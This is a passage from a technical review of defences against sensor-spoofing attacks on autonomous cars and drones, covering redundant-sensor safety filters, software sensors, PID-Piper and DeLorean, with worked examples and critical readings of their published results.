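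A third position sensor, such as LiDAR matched against a map, makes it possible to tell which position sensor has the constant offset. Any two of the four sensors now include a position sensor, so the car is 2-sparse observable. A second wheel-speed sensor would also bring the total to four but would not help, because without GPS and the camera the car would still have no measurement of its position. Apollo had only GPS and LiDAR as sources of absolute position, so no filter could have guaranteed the correct position if either might have been spoofed.

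A second GPS receiver is a poor choice for the third sensor because one transmitter can reach every receiver on the car, and two receivers with the same false position would outvote the camera. Since the theory counts compromised sensors rather than attacks, $s$ should include every sensor that a single attack can reach.

### The cost of the search

The number of subsets is

$$\frac{p!}{(p-s)!\,s!}$$

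A full search must check 8 subsets when 1 of 8 sensors is spoofed, 462 when 5 of 11 are, and about 30 million when 10 of 30 are. A car or drone with fewer than a dozen sensors can usually run the full search. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as sensors are added. Fawzi and colleagues proposed a faster method based on compressed sensing, a technique for recovering signals in which most entries are zero.

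Majority voting is faster if there are enough sensors. The software splits the vehicle's motion into independent modes, and each sensor that can determine a mode on its own votes for a value. If at least $2s+1$ sensors can vote on every mode, the $s+1$ or more unspoofed ones always outvote the spoofed ones. In the car example, this is a vote among three position sensors. A drone's northward and eastward motions follow identical equations, so no single sensor can determine that shared mode, but the software can treat the two directions separately.

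When fewer sensors vote, a false value can win the vote. Tan and colleagues then keep every value that has enough votes, but the number of combinations of these values grows exponentially with the number of modes. A second method, which needs less computation, takes the worst value for each mode, adds these up and chooses a command that would be safe even then, without working out which combinations are possible. They simulated an unstable system with four modes and 11 sensors, 5 of them spoofed. Both methods kept the system within its limits, but the second changed the commands more.

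### Why noise lets a slow drift hide

Noise makes even unspoofed sensors disagree slightly, so the software can't require an exact fit. Mishra and colleagues run a separate Kalman filter for each subset of $p-s$ sensors. They accept a subset if, over a long window, the average squared residual of each sensor in it is no larger than noise would explain.

Under the same condition on the number of sensors, this gives the best accuracy that any method could guarantee. With three equally good position sensors, one of them spoofed, the long-run error is no worse than that of a filter that uses two unspoofed sensors. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because the attacker could make the spoofed sensor report only zeros, which would leave the vehicle with two useful sensors. But the guarantee covers only the average error over time, so it allows large errors that are brief. An error of 3 metres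 that lasts for two seconds adds only 0.3 square metres to the mean squared error over a minute, but a car can leave its lane in those two seconds.

The drift that wheel speed exposed in the example can now go undetected if it is slow enough. Suppose position readings are accurate to 1 metre, wheel speed is accurate to 0.1 metres per second, and the window lasts ten seconds. The true speed could be 0.1 metres per second above the wheel reading, and the position error could change from 1 metre behind to 1 metre ahead over the window, which would look like another 0.2 metres per second. A GPS drift of 0.3 metres per second is therefore still consistent with the wheel speed. The same is true in every later window, and after a minute the GPS position is 18 metres off.

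The camera and GPS positions differ long before that and move steadily apart, but both remain plausible, and the difference doesn't show which is wrong. A longer window would catch slower drifts, but only down to 0.1 metres per second, because the wheel sensor's own error may be that large.

In this example, adding LiDAR as a third position sensor puts a fixed maximum on an error that would otherwise grow without limit. Every subset of three sensors then contains at least one unspoofed position reading. That reading is within 1 metre of the true position, and a plausible position must be within 1 metre of the reading, so no plausible position is more than 2 metres off.

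Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, put this reasoning into a form that a drone can compute in flight. For each subset $\Gamma$ of $p-s$ sensors, they solve

$$\min_{x,\,d} \; d \quad \text{subject to} \quad -d \le O_\Gamma x - Y_\Gamma \le d$$

where $O_\Gamma$ and $Y_\Gamma$ stack the matrices and readings of the sensors in the subset, and the inequality applies to every reading. The result is the state with the smallest worst mismatch, $d_\Gamma$. If $d_\Gamma$ exceeds the known noise limit $d_{\max}$, no state fits and the subset drops out. Otherwise, the plausible states for that subset lie in a box around the solution that extends at most

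$$\frac{d_{\max} + d_\Gamma}{m(O_\Gamma)}$$

in each direction. The number $m(O_\Gamma)$ measures how strongly the readings react to the state: it is the smallest effect that a change of one unit in the state can have on the most affected reading. Poorly placed sensors make it small and the box large. Predicting the present state from the start of the window can enlarge the box further.

### Commands that are safe for every plausible state

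A vehicle may not need to guess which of two plausible positions is correct. A safety filter changes a controller's command as little as possible to keep the vehicle within a safe set of states. Versions designed for sensor attacks adjust the command just enough to keep the vehicle safe whichever plausible state is the true one.

The safe set contains the states for which $Hx + q \ge 0$. Each row of this inequality is a safety margin, such as the distance to a boundary. If the controller asks for $u_{\text{nom}}$, the filter computes

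$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(Ax + Bu) + q \ge (1-\gamma)(Hx + q) \;\text{ for every plausible } x$$

The constraint allows each margin to shrink by at most a fraction $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 per step, so the vehicle slows as it approaches a boundary and doesn't cross it. If some command always satisfies the constraint when the state is known, the margin is called a control barrier function. For noisy sensors, Tan and colleagues subtract an extra amount from the left side of the constraint to cover each box of plausible states.

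Suppose the example car must not pass a stop line at 40 metres, and its plausible positions are 20 and 25 metres. For simplicity, let the command set the speed directly, with steps of 0.1 seconds and $\gamma = 0.05$. From 20 metres the car may travel at up to 10 metres per second, and from 25 metres at up to 7.5. A request for 9 metres per second becomes 7.5. This lower speed is unnecessary if the car is really at 20 metres, but it is safe in both cases.

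Sometimes no single command is safe for every plausible state. For example, if a vehicle must stay between 0 and 40 metres and its plausible positions are −1 and 41, it would have to move forwards in one case and backwards in the other. With $2s$-sparse observability and no noise, this can't happen, because only the true state is plausible and a control barrier function guarantees a safe command for it. With only $s$-sparse observability, the vehicle is safe as long as the filter keeps finding a solution, but it is difficult to check in advance whether it will.

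The 2024 paper by Tan and colleagues offers one test. For an $s$-sparse observable system, a solution always exists if $HB$ has full row rank, which means the commands can raise all the safety margins independently. Many ordinary safe sets fail this test. For example, a set with an upper and a lower limit on the same quantity always fails, because moving away from one limit means moving towards the other. The test also does not account for limits on the command, although every real motor has them.

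More usefully, the same paper shows that the filter can guarantee safety when the safe set depends only on quantities the attacker can't falsify. If an attacker spoofs one sensor on a vehicle with two sensors each for its position and velocity along two axes, the vehicle may be unable to determine its position. It can still determine its velocity from the unspoofed position readings. The filter can therefore enforce a speed limit under any such attack, but it can't guarantee that the vehicle stays inside a fence.

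### Simulations and a drone flight

Tan and colleagues simulated such a vehicle with three of its eight sensors spoofed. The attacker used the equations of motion to produce readings consistent with a false starting state. The search found four plausible states, and the filter kept both the real path and the false one within limits on position and speed. Because these limits had both upper and lower bounds, they failed the paper's test, and the theory did not guarantee a solution in advance.

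The 2025 flights used a Holybro X500 drone with the PX4 autopilot. The drone's full equations of motion are nonlinear, so the researchers let the autopilot handle tilt and thrust and modelled only horizontal position and velocity. In their model, velocity approaches the commanded value after a short lag. The filter received two copies of each position and velocity reading, eight in all, which made the system 1-sparse observable. When the filter found no solution, it sent the drone a command to stop moving.

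The drone flew from corner to corner of a square whose boundary was 3 metres from the centre in each direction. The attack altered one copy of the position along one axis by freezing it at 2.5 metres, adding random noise, dividing it by four or shifting it by 1.5 metres. An ordinary safety filter was running throughout, but the drone still crossed the boundary when the reading was frozen, divided or shifted. Once the researchers switched on the new filter, the drone returned and stayed inside, though with the shifted reading it kept further from one side than necessary.

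These flights test the calculation more than the defence. The drone carried two flight controllers, each with its own GPS receiver, but the second set of readings was an exact software copy of the first, so the two sets had no independent noise. The autopilot also controlled velocity using its own unaltered estimate, so the order to stop worked as intended. A counterfeit GPS signal could have corrupted that estimate as well.

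A real spoofing signal would also break the assumption that only one reading is spoofed. It could falsify four of the eight readings by shifting both horizontal positions and both velocities in one estimate, and it could reach both receivers. Tan and colleagues leave tests with independent estimates and physical attacks to future work. The flights show that a drone can compute the filter in real time, but without those tests they provide little evidence of how the filter would cope with a GPS spoofer.

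### Wrapping a learned controller

The filter works the same way however the controller chose its command. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*, prove safety for any requested command, provided that the sensors are sufficiently redundant and the filter always finds a solution. A neural network can therefore replace the conventional controller without any analysis of its weights. The bound on command error described earlier was almost useless for a network that reacts sharply to small changes in its input, but such reactions do not affect this guarantee, because the filter checks each command after the network produces it.

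At every step, the network receives its usual input and proposes a command. Separately, the reconstruction software uses recent readings from all the sensors and the recent commands to list the plausible states. It must use the commands the vehicle carried out, because the network's proposals would give a wrong prediction whenever the filter had changed them. The filter then sends the motors the permitted command closest to the network's proposal.

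A simulation in the same paper comes close to this arrangement, although its controller was conventional. A small wheeled vehicle had five sensors, which measured its two position coordinates, its heading, and its distance and direction from a fixed point. A remote controller steered using only the two coordinate readings, and the attacker spoofed both. Without the filter, the vehicle left the permitted band, which extended 3 metres to either side of a centre line, while the controller's readings showed it still inside. With the filter, which used all five sensors, the vehicle stayed inside the band even though the controller was still acting on the false position.

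The filter only keeps the vehicle inside the safe set. A network that acts on a false position can still steer the vehicle to the wrong place, so a delivery drone could leave its parcel at the wrong house if that house is inside the fence. If only one state is plausible, the software can prevent this by giving the reconstructed state to the network as well as the filter. Fawzi and colleagues prove that for linear systems an engineer can design the attack-resistant estimator separately and combine it with any standard controller that works on the true state. Without noise, a network used as that controller would receive the correct state and behave as it would without an attack.

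Small model errors make the reconstructed state inexact. Tan and colleagues show that if each sufficiently large group of unspoofed sensors locates the starting state to within a distance $\delta$, every plausible starting state is within $4\delta$ of the true one. If $\delta$ is half a metre, the error is at most 2 metres. The lane-keeping network from the earlier example changes its steering by at most 4 degrees per metre, so its steering could be off by up to 8 degrees. If several states are plausible, there is no single correct input to give the network, and none of these papers tested what a learned controller would do with a false state.

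A network that steers directly from camera images can't use a reconstructed position, but a filter can still act on its output. The filter works only if the other sensors determine the state and the boundary can be expressed in terms of that state. A fence or a mapped lane edge can be expressed this way, but a pedestrian whom only the spoofed camera can see cannot. The drone version also needs a network that commands velocities, because one that sets rotor speeds directly would bypass the autopilot that the simplified model relies on.

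### Filters that assume a limit on the error

Another family of safety filters starts from a single state estimate and a known limit on how wrong it can be. Suppose the rate at which a safety margin changes, plus an allowance that grows with the margin, is $a(x) + b(x)u$. The term $b(x)u$ is the part that the command controls, and the vehicle is safe as long as the sum never falls below zero. A measurement-robust control barrier function applies this rule at the estimate $\hat{x}$ and requires some extra room:

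$$a(\hat{x}) + b(\hat{x})u - \rho \ge 0$$

The amount $\rho$ compensates for the error in $\hat{x}$. If it's too small, the vehicle can hit an obstacle, and if it's too large, the filter may not allow any command. Other filters allow only commands that are safe for every state within the error limit, as the filters for plausible states do. That can leave a vehicle stuck in front of an obstacle when it isn't clear which side it should pass on.

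In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) propose two filters as a compromise. The first uses the worst value of $a(x)$ within the error limit but evaluates $b(x)$ only at the estimate, so that the vehicle can commit to one side. After each calculation, a quick check can confirm that the command is safe for every state within the limit. The second filter, which has no formal guarantee, replaces the worst-case search with a neural network that outputs $\rho$. They trained the network to imitate the first filter, then adjusted it in simulated runs to make it less cautious.

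In 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights past an obstacle, with the larger of two reported errors, 17.7% of flights ended unsafely with a standard filter and none did with either of the new filters. The learned filter needed 0.57 milliseconds per step, compared with 45 for a filter that covered every possible state. A second test used a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot that underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and added a constant sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten trials with the learned filter, and in seven with the standard one. Only the filter was learned in these tests, and the controller simply steered towards the goal.

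The 15-centimetre error resembles a mild spoofing attack, but the researchers had set the error limit to cover it. A spoofer can exceed that limit. GPS spoofing moved Apollo's estimate by more than 2 metres within ten seconds, and a filter that allowed for half a metre would have treated a state outside the road as safely inside it. An alarm on the residuals doesn't limit the total error either, because it restricts only how fast a stealthy attack can move the estimate, and the error keeps growing.

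Redundant sensors can supply the position error limit that a measurement-robust filter needs. In the car example with noisy readings and three position sensors, every plausible position was within 2 metres of the truth, however far off the false GPS reading was. The filter could take one of those positions as its estimate and 2 metres as its error limit. With only two position sensors, the limit would have to cover the gap between the two plausible positions, which the attacker can widen at will. A drone whose only absolute position comes from GPS isn't even 1-sparse observable, so its present readings set no limit. Any limit has to come from a state recorded before the attack and a model of how the drone has moved since.

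## Software sensors and PID-Piper: replacing a reading or a command with a prediction

A drone that gets its absolute position only from GPS has to rely on a model of its own motion while someone is spoofing the signal. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, used such a model to predict what each sensor should read. They called these predictions software sensors and gave them to the vehicle's ordinary controller. Dash, Li and colleagues (2021), in *PID-Piper*, instead trained a neural network to predict the controller's command, and sent the predicted command to the motors during an attack.

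### A model that includes the controller

Software sensors start from a linear model like the one used for redundant sensors, but its input $u_k$ is the autopilot's target rather than its motor command. The model therefore covers the controller and the motors as well as the airframe. For a quadrotor, the state $x_k$ has 12 entries: position, orientation, velocity and rate of turn, each with three components.

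Choi and colleagues found the matrices by system identification, which means fitting a model's unknown coefficients to recorded behaviour. They ran randomly generated missions without attacks and logged the targets and the resulting states. After converting the logs to a common sampling rate, they used MATLAB to find the coefficients that minimised prediction error. This takes much less data than training a neural network, because engineers choose the form of the equations beforehand for each type of vehicle.

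Further formulas convert the predicted state into sensor readings. The predicted position serves directly as the GPS reading, changes in predicted velocity give the accelerometer reading, and predicted altitude gives the barometer's pressure reading.

### Drift correction and the switch

Small errors in the model add up, so the program resets it to the real readings at the start of every short window. On the 3DR Solo, a commercial quadrotor, a window lasts 575 milliseconds. The model also leaves out wind, which rarely changes much in half a second, so the program averages the prediction error over one window and subtracts that average from the predictions in the next.

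Within each window, the program adds up the absolute differences between a sensor's real and predicted readings. If the total passes a threshold, the program replaces that sensor's readings with the predictions and keeps using the other sensors. This combines the alarm with a simple form of attack diagnosis. The threshold is the largest total in the attack-free logs plus a margin. The program is meant to return to the real sensor once the total has stayed below a lower threshold for long enough. However, the published pseudocode never resets the total during recovery, so a working version must differ from it.

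Copying sensor readings into the model has to stop when the alarm goes off, because a spoofed reading would corrupt the model. Drift correction therefore ends just as the controller starts to depend on the model's predictions.

A stealthy attack can also corrupt the model before the alarm goes off, because the program copies sensor readings into it. Choi and colleagues shifted the GPS longitude of a small rover by about a metre while it drove straight, keeping the error below the threshold, and the rover gradually veered right. They assumed the attacker didn't know the route, so when the rover turned sharply, the false readings no longer matched its motion and the alarm went off. The software sensor stopped the drift but couldn't correct the error that had already built up, probably because the program had been copying false positions into the model.

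### Enough time for an emergency landing

Choi and colleagues tested four simulated vehicles and two real ones, the Solo and the rover, and falsified the sensor readings in software. When all three of the Solo's gyroscopes gave a false roll rate, the hovering drone overturned and crashed. With software sensors, it held its position but rocked more than usual. A majority vote among the gyroscopes would have failed because all three were wrong. In another flight, a 20-metre GPS error caused only a small deviation from a square course.

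Software sensors' predictions don't stay accurate for long. In simulated light and moderate winds, the vehicle stayed within the permitted error for at least 10 seconds, but for much less time in winds above 20 miles per hour. With all the gyroscopes spoofed, recovery lasted only 3 seconds, though blending in orientation from the accelerometer and magnetometer extended it. Software sensors are intended to provide time for an emergency landing or a human takeover, not to replace a sensor for a whole mission. The extra calculations lengthened the control cycle by at most 6.9% for one sensor and 8.8% for several.

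All these vehicles used conventional controllers. If a neural network replaced the controller, the matrices would no longer describe the vehicle's response to a target, and an engineer would have to fit them again. A linear model might also fit poorly if the network reacted sharply to small changes. Modelling only the vehicle's response to motor commands would be simpler, because those predictions would work with any controller.

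### Why PID-Piper predicts the command

Dash and colleagues first studied how a conventional PID controller responds to GPS spoofing. On a straight stretch of a drone flight, position errors of up to 0.2 metres made the commanded roll angle swing between −10 and 20 degrees, when it should have stayed near zero. That is roughly 100 degrees per metre, so neural networks are not the only controllers that react extremely to small state errors. They attributed the swings partly to closely related inputs, such as velocity and acceleration, which spread one error through the calculation. The controller also kept increasing its correction because the error didn't go away.

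They then compared predicting the state with predicting the command. Both versions used a long short-term memory (LSTM) neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next. One version predicted the drone's state and passed it to the PID controller, much as software sensors do, while the other predicted the roll command directly. The table gives the average difference between the roll commands under each version during a GPS attack and those in an attack-free flight.

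| Method | Original inputs | Without closely related inputs |
|---|---|---|
| PID controller alone | 8.09° | – |
| Predicted state, then PID controller | 6.16° | 3.91° |
| Predicted command | 5.85° | 0.86° |

With the original inputs, predicting the command helped only slightly more than predicting the state. Most of the improvement came from removing closely related inputs. Dash and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the PID controller overreacting to any error left in the predicted state. That's plausible, but the command network kept 24 inputs and the state network only 6, and the test covered one drone on one route.

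The 24 inputs include the target position, the estimated distance from it, the uncertainty of the position, the vehicle's orientation and its rate of turn. Dash and colleagues removed the raw GPS and IMU readings. They recorded 30 attack-free missions per vehicle, including straight lines, circles, polygons and routes with several waypoints. They used 24 to train the network to reproduce the PID controller's output and kept six for testing.

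Inside the network, gates give each input a weight between 0 and 1. Dash and colleagues expect this weight to drop towards 0 when an input suddenly departs from its recent values, which would keep a false reading from affecting the command. However, the training data contained no attacks, so the network was never trained to ignore false readings.

### The alarm and the handover

The PID controller and the network both calculate a command every control cycle, but normally only the PID controller's command reaches the motors. The alarm applies a cumulative-sum test to the size of the difference between the two commands. When the running total passes a threshold of 18 to 24 degrees, depending on the vehicle and the axis, the network's command replaces the PID controller's. Control returns to the PID controller once the two commands agree again. The alarm doesn't identify the spoofed sensor,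 and it doesn't have to, because PID-Piper replaces the whole command.

Anyone implementing the published version would have to fix two details. Its cumulative-sum formula doesn't stop the total at zero, so it can become very negative during a calm flight, which would delay the alarm. The pseudocode also cancels recovery at the start of every cycle, so the network would usually be in control for only one cycle at a time.

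### How the two methods compared

Dash and colleagues simulated 30 missions with overt attacks that falsified gyroscope readings by more than 20 degrees or GPS readings by more than 20 metres. Some attacks came at vulnerable moments such as landing. They counted a mission as successful if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling. They ran another 30 missions without attacks to measure false alarms.

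| Outcome | Software sensors | PID-Piper |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked missions: success | 4 | 25 |
| Attacked missions: missed the destination | 15 | 5 |
| Attacked missions: crashed or stalled | 11 | 0 |
| Normal missions: recovery activated | 6 | 3 |
| Normal missions: failed as a result | 3 | 0 |

PID-Piper's success rate was 83%, against 13% for software sensors. PID-Piper's five failed missions ended an average of 14.5 metres from the destination. Dash and colleagues attribute such failures to attacks late in the mission, which left too little time to correct the course. They also adapted SAVIOR, the motion-model detector, to take over control after an alarm, but the adapted version completed none of the missions. On two real drones and a rover, PID-Piper succeeded in about 87% of attacked missions.

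The reported 0% false-positive rate counts only attack-free missions that failed because of an unnecessary recovery. By the usual definition, PID-Piper raised a false alarm in 10% of missions and software sensors in 20%.

The comparison favours PID-Piper in two ways. Choi and colleagues' program wasn't publicly available, so Dash and colleagues wrote their own version, which may have performed worse than the original. Missions also lasted about three minutes on average, while Choi and colleagues had promised only enough time for an emergency response. The 11 crashes and stalls are a more serious problem for software sensors, which were meant to prevent crashes, but that figure includes vehicles that only stopped making progress.

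Dash and colleagues also tested stealthy attacks, using the largest false readings that each method would miss. On a simulated straight flight of 5 kilometres, the drone ended less than 10 metres off course with PID-Piper and more than 140 metres off with software sensors. The software sensors' alarm resets its error total in each window, so an attacker can repeat a small error indefinitely, whereas PID-Piper's total carries over. On real vehicles, PID-Piper increased the autopilot's processor time by an average of 6.35%, similar to software sensors.

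### What still ties the network to the sensors

Removing the raw GPS readings didn't make the network independent of GPS. The autopilot calculates the distance from the target using its estimated position, so spoofing that moves the estimate by 20 metres can change this input by the same amount. The gates may discount a sudden jump, but if the false offset persists, the network's recent inputs will soon contain it too. Past and present values will then agree, leaving no mismatch to keep the gates closed. This may be why Dash and colleagues excluded persistent, drastic attacks from their threat model, along with attacks on all sensors at once.

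Later descriptions of PID-Piper differ on whether its network uses current sensor measurements. *Recovering Autonomous Robotic Vehicles from Physical Attacks* (Dash and Pattabiraman, 2022) lists current GPS and IMU measurements among the network's inputs. The abstract of Dash's 2025 thesis, *Software solutions for mitigating physical attacks against robotic autonomous vehicles*, describes the controller as using "a system model instead of corrupted sensor inputs". The published algorithm fits the 2022 description better, because it passes the current state, calculated from sensor measurements, to the network in every cycle.

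This dependence becomes more serious when an attacker spoofs several sensors. In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) point out that a predictive model always has some error, which is small enough to tolerate with one spoofed sensor but grows with several. In their tests, PID-Piper's success rate was 100% when one type of sensor was spoofed and 20% when two were.

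Errors in software sensors can combine. Suppose a drone's gyroscopes are spoofed and its predicted orientation is wrong by 1 degree. The controller uses the prediction to level the drone, so the drone actually tilts by 1 degree and accelerates sideways at about 0.17 metres per second squared. With a working GPS receiver, the controller could detect and correct the movement. If a prediction has replaced GPS as well, the drone will be about 8.6 metres off course after ten seconds, with no position measurement to correct it.

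PID-Piper has a similar problem, although its network calculates the command directly. If an attacker spoofs only the gyroscope, the network still receives a correct distance from the target. If the attacker also spoofs GPS, both inputs are wrong, possibly in a combination that never occurred in training.

### Using either method with a learned main controller

Software sensors could supply readings to a neural network as easily as to a PID controller if the vehicle model were suitable. The network would still have to tolerate the errors in those readings, and Choi and colleagues' tests don't show whether it could.

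PID-Piper put a learned controller in charge of real vehicles during attacks, but as a backup for a PID controller. If the main controller were also a network, an engineer could train a second network to imitate it. The alarm would then work only if the two networks reacted differently to false readings. If the second network were a perfect copy with the same inputs, the difference between the two networks' commands would stay at zero even during an attack.

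## DeLorean: rebuilding only the states that spoofed sensors supplied

Software sensors and PID-Piper both work poorly when an attacker spoofs several types of sensor at once. Dash and colleagues built DeLorean to handle such attacks. It identifies which sensors are giving false readings and predicts only the states that depend on them, while live readings supply the rest. If someone spoofs a drone's GPS, for example, DeLorean predicts the drone's position and velocity but still takes its altitude from the barometer and its orientation from the gyroscope.

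DeLorean makes its prediction by rolling forward from a stored state, an idea from Kong, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber-Physical System Checkpointing and Recovery*. The equations in that earlier method keep the readings of intact sensors, although Dash and colleagues describe it as discarding every sensor. It had no way to find out which sensors were intact, and DeLorean's main addition is that diagnosis. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Attack-recovery for Cyber-physical Systems Using Linear-quadratic Regulator*, avoided the problem by predicting the whole state.

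### Storing states until the alarm

During normal operation, DeLorean records the vehicle's state in successive windows of fixed length (15.5 seconds for one of the test drones). It keeps the latest complete window and the one it is still filling, and deletes anything older. An alarm stops the recording. Because the attack may have started before the alarm, DeLorean discards the unfinished window and relies on the complete one.

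Suppose a drone flies east at a constant 2 metres per second, and DeLorean's windows end after 15.5, 31 and 46.5 seconds. After 37 seconds, an attacker starts adding an eastward error to the drone's GPS position that grows by 10 metres every second. The alarm goes off at 40 seconds, when the drone is 80 metres from its starting point but its GPS reading is 110. DeLorean discards everything it has recorded since 31 seconds, so the last trusted position is 62 metres from the start.

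The alarm comes from PID-Piper's detector, which doesn't identify the spoofed sensor.

### Diagnosis from sudden changes

For each quantity in the state, DeLorean takes the last four values and calculates two changes:

$$e_t = |x_t - x_{t-1}|, \qquad e_{t-1} = |x_{t-2} - x_{t-3}|$$

It compares both with a threshold

$$\delta = \text{median}(e) + 3\,\text{stdev}(e)$$

which Dash and colleagues calculated from 15 to 25 attack-free missions for each vehicle. On a home-built drone with a Pixhawk flight controller, $\delta$ was 3.4 metres for position along one horizontal axis and 12.2 degrees for roll.

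A factor graph then links these changes to a verdict on each sensor. Such a graph splits a large probability calculation into small functions that each involve only a few quantities. DeLorean's function for one quantity is

$$\psi(e_{t-1}, e_t, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e_{t-1} > \delta,\; e_t > \delta \text{ and } s = \text{malicious} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the verdict, either malicious or benign. If the example drone has the Pixhawk thresholds and DeLorean compares states one second apart, the last four GPS positions are 74, 86, 98 and 110 metres. Both changes are 12 metres, well above 3.4, so the function equals 1 for "malicious". Orientation and barometric altitude haven't jumped, so DeLorean removes only GPS.

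This function can only equal 0 or 1, so the probabilities have little effect, and the verdict on each quantity depends on whether both changes were too large. The published formula also multiplies the functions together, which would flag GPS only if every position and velocity value had jumped, but the accompanying description suggests that a jump in some of them is enough.

Requiring two large changes keeps a brief disturbance from being mistaken for an attack. But the formula as published would also miss one of the simplest attacks. If the attacker adds 30 metres at once and then holds the offset constant, the four positions are 74, 106, 108 and 110. The first change is 32 metres, but the next is 2 and all later ones look normal, so the function never reaches 1. Dash and colleagues used what they call variable errors and report correct diagnoses for every attack on one or two types of sensor,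 so either the false readings kept jumping or their program does more than the formula.

### Rolling forward and joining the states

DeLorean next predicts the states that GPS can no longer supply. Starting with the trusted state at time $t_s$, it repeats

$$x_r(t+1) = f(x_r(t), u(t))$$

until it reaches the time $t_a$ at which recovery begins. The function $f$ is a model of the vehicle's motion, and $u$ holds the recorded thrust and rotor commands. Dash and colleagues took the form of the equations from physics and fitted the coefficients to recorded missions. The combined state is

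$$X'(t_a) = [\,x_c(t_a),\; x_r(t_a)\,]$$

where $x_c$ contains the states from intact sensors and $x_r$ the predicted ones.

In the example, the prediction covers the nine seconds from 31 to 40. If the model's acceleration is wrong by a constant 0.05 metres per second squared, the rebuilt position is off by 2 metres and the rebuilt velocity by 0.45 metres per second. The controller then acts on a position of about 82 metres instead of 110.

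The intact readings go directly into the combined state, but the formula doesn't use them to correct the predicted values. That could matter in wind, because the published equations for the quadcopter include thrust, tilt and gravity but not wind or air resistance. A drone hovering in a steady wind leans into it, and from that lean the equations predict that it will accelerate. A lean of 2 degrees would put the predicted position about 17 metres off after ten seconds, even though an intact accelerometer could show that the drone wasn't speeding up. Most of the simulated missions succeeded in winds of up to 10 metres per second, so the program probably compensates for wind in a way the equations don't show.

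### A flight that discarded every sensor

Zhang and colleagues distrust all the sensors, which may seem safer because it rules out a wrong diagnosis. Their method predicts the whole state forward in time, then uses a linear-quadratic regulator, the type of controller that steers Apollo, to calculate a series of commands in advance. The commands must bring the vehicle to a target region before a safety deadline and keep it there for a while, with a margin for the prediction's growing uncertainty.

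That margin soon uses up the available space. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a quadrotor with a false altitude reading, the commands covered 4.2 seconds under the smallest disturbance they tried. Under a disturbance eight times as large, the commands covered only 0.3 seconds, which left no time to hold the drone in the target region. They tested the method only in simulation, on five linear models, including the quadrotor, a motor and an electrical circuit.

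Dash and colleagues put this recovery method on the Pixhawk drone and falsified its GPS and accelerometer readings. The drone was supposed to climb to 10 metres, fly straight and land. The first attack came during takeoff and lasted 25 seconds. The barometer still worked, but the method had discarded its readings along with those from every other sensor. The method's predicted altitude stayed too low, so it kept commanding a climb, and the drone reached 18 metres. During a later attack, the method had no reliable estimate of the drone's descent speed. The landing took about 20 seconds longer than planned and ended 15 metres from the target.

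A drone using DeLorean flew a similar mission with the same two types of sensor spoofed. DeLorean kept the other sensors in use, limited the deviation during takeoff to 1.5 metres and landed the drone at its destination. The mission took 2.5% longer than normal, compared with 18.75% when the drone discarded every sensor. The comparison isn't quite even, because the attack during landing lasted 20 seconds with DeLorean and 30 seconds in the other flight. A constant acceleration error would cause more than twice the position error over the longer attack. The takeoff is better evidence, since both attacks lasted the same time and the barometer that DeLorean kept using explains the difference.

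### Results by number of spoofed sensors

The full evaluation covered three real drones, a real rover, and a simulated quadcopter and rover. Dash and colleagues ran 340 missions along straight, circular, polygonal and multi-waypoint routes. They added the false readings in software, with GPS errors of 5 to 50 metres, and assumed that each attack had a range of 200 metres. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second would cross that distance in 20 seconds.

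In tests on 100 simulated missions, DeLorean identified the spoofed sensors in 95% of cases on average, with 100% when one or two sensor types were spoofed and 90% when three or four were. The alternatives, which flagged a sensor when its readings differed too much from a prediction by SAVIOR, PID-Piper or an EKF, averaged between 56% and 62.5%. In only 20 attack-free missions in a moderate wind, DeLorean wrongly flagged a sensor in one (5%), compared with three or four (15% to 20%) for the others.

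The next table gives the recovery results in simulation. A sensor type covers every sensor of that kind on the vehicle, so spoofing "one type" could mean spoofing all three gyroscopes. Mission delay is relative to an attack-free flight.

| Sensor types spoofed | Success: DeLorean | Success: all sensors discarded | Delay: DeLorean | Delay: all sensors discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 2.4% | 14.5% |
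| 2 | 100% | 84% | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 84% | 7.8% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 88% | 82% | 10.3% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 82% | 82% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

DeLorean's advantage shrinks as more sensors are spoofed and disappears when all of them are, because both methods then perform the same calculation. Vehicles using software sensors or PID-Piper crashed in every mission in which three or more sensor types were spoofed.

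The success rate of 82% with all five sensor types spoofed is surprisingly high for a vehicle with no usable readings. The definition of success probably raises the rate, because the 10-metre limit, taken from PID-Piper's tests, applies only at the end of a mission. When an attack ended early enough, GPS could guide the vehicle back before the mission ended. These rates therefore measure how well a vehicle survives a temporary attack more than how well it navigates through a long one.

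On the four real vehicles, DeLorean succeeded in every mission with up to three sensor types spoofed, in 80% to 90% of missions with four, and in 80% with five. Dash and colleagues report an overall success rate of 93%. No vehicle crashed, and the failed missions ended an average of 15.6 metres from the target. With three sensor types spoofed, three of the vehicles had diagnosis rates of only 80% or 90% but still completed every mission, so a wrong diagnosis didn't always cause a failure.

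DeLorean used only about 7.5% more processor time on average and roughly half a megabyte of memory. Missions under attack used 14% to 22% more battery, partly because recovery made the motors work harder and for longer. A drone near the limit of its range might not have that much charge left.

### The cost of a long window

The window must be longer than the detection delay. To measure that delay, Dash and colleagues added a small constant error to the readings. PID-Piper's detector found the attack within 3.3 seconds when they falsified every sensor, but took 15 to 18 seconds when they falsified only GPS. They set the windows at 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle.

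A longer window makes the roll-forward start from an older state, and its error grows in the meantime. The same acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the predicted position 22.5 metres off after 30 seconds, compared with 2.5 metres after 10. Kong and colleagues derived a limit on the error for a linear model after $N$ steps:

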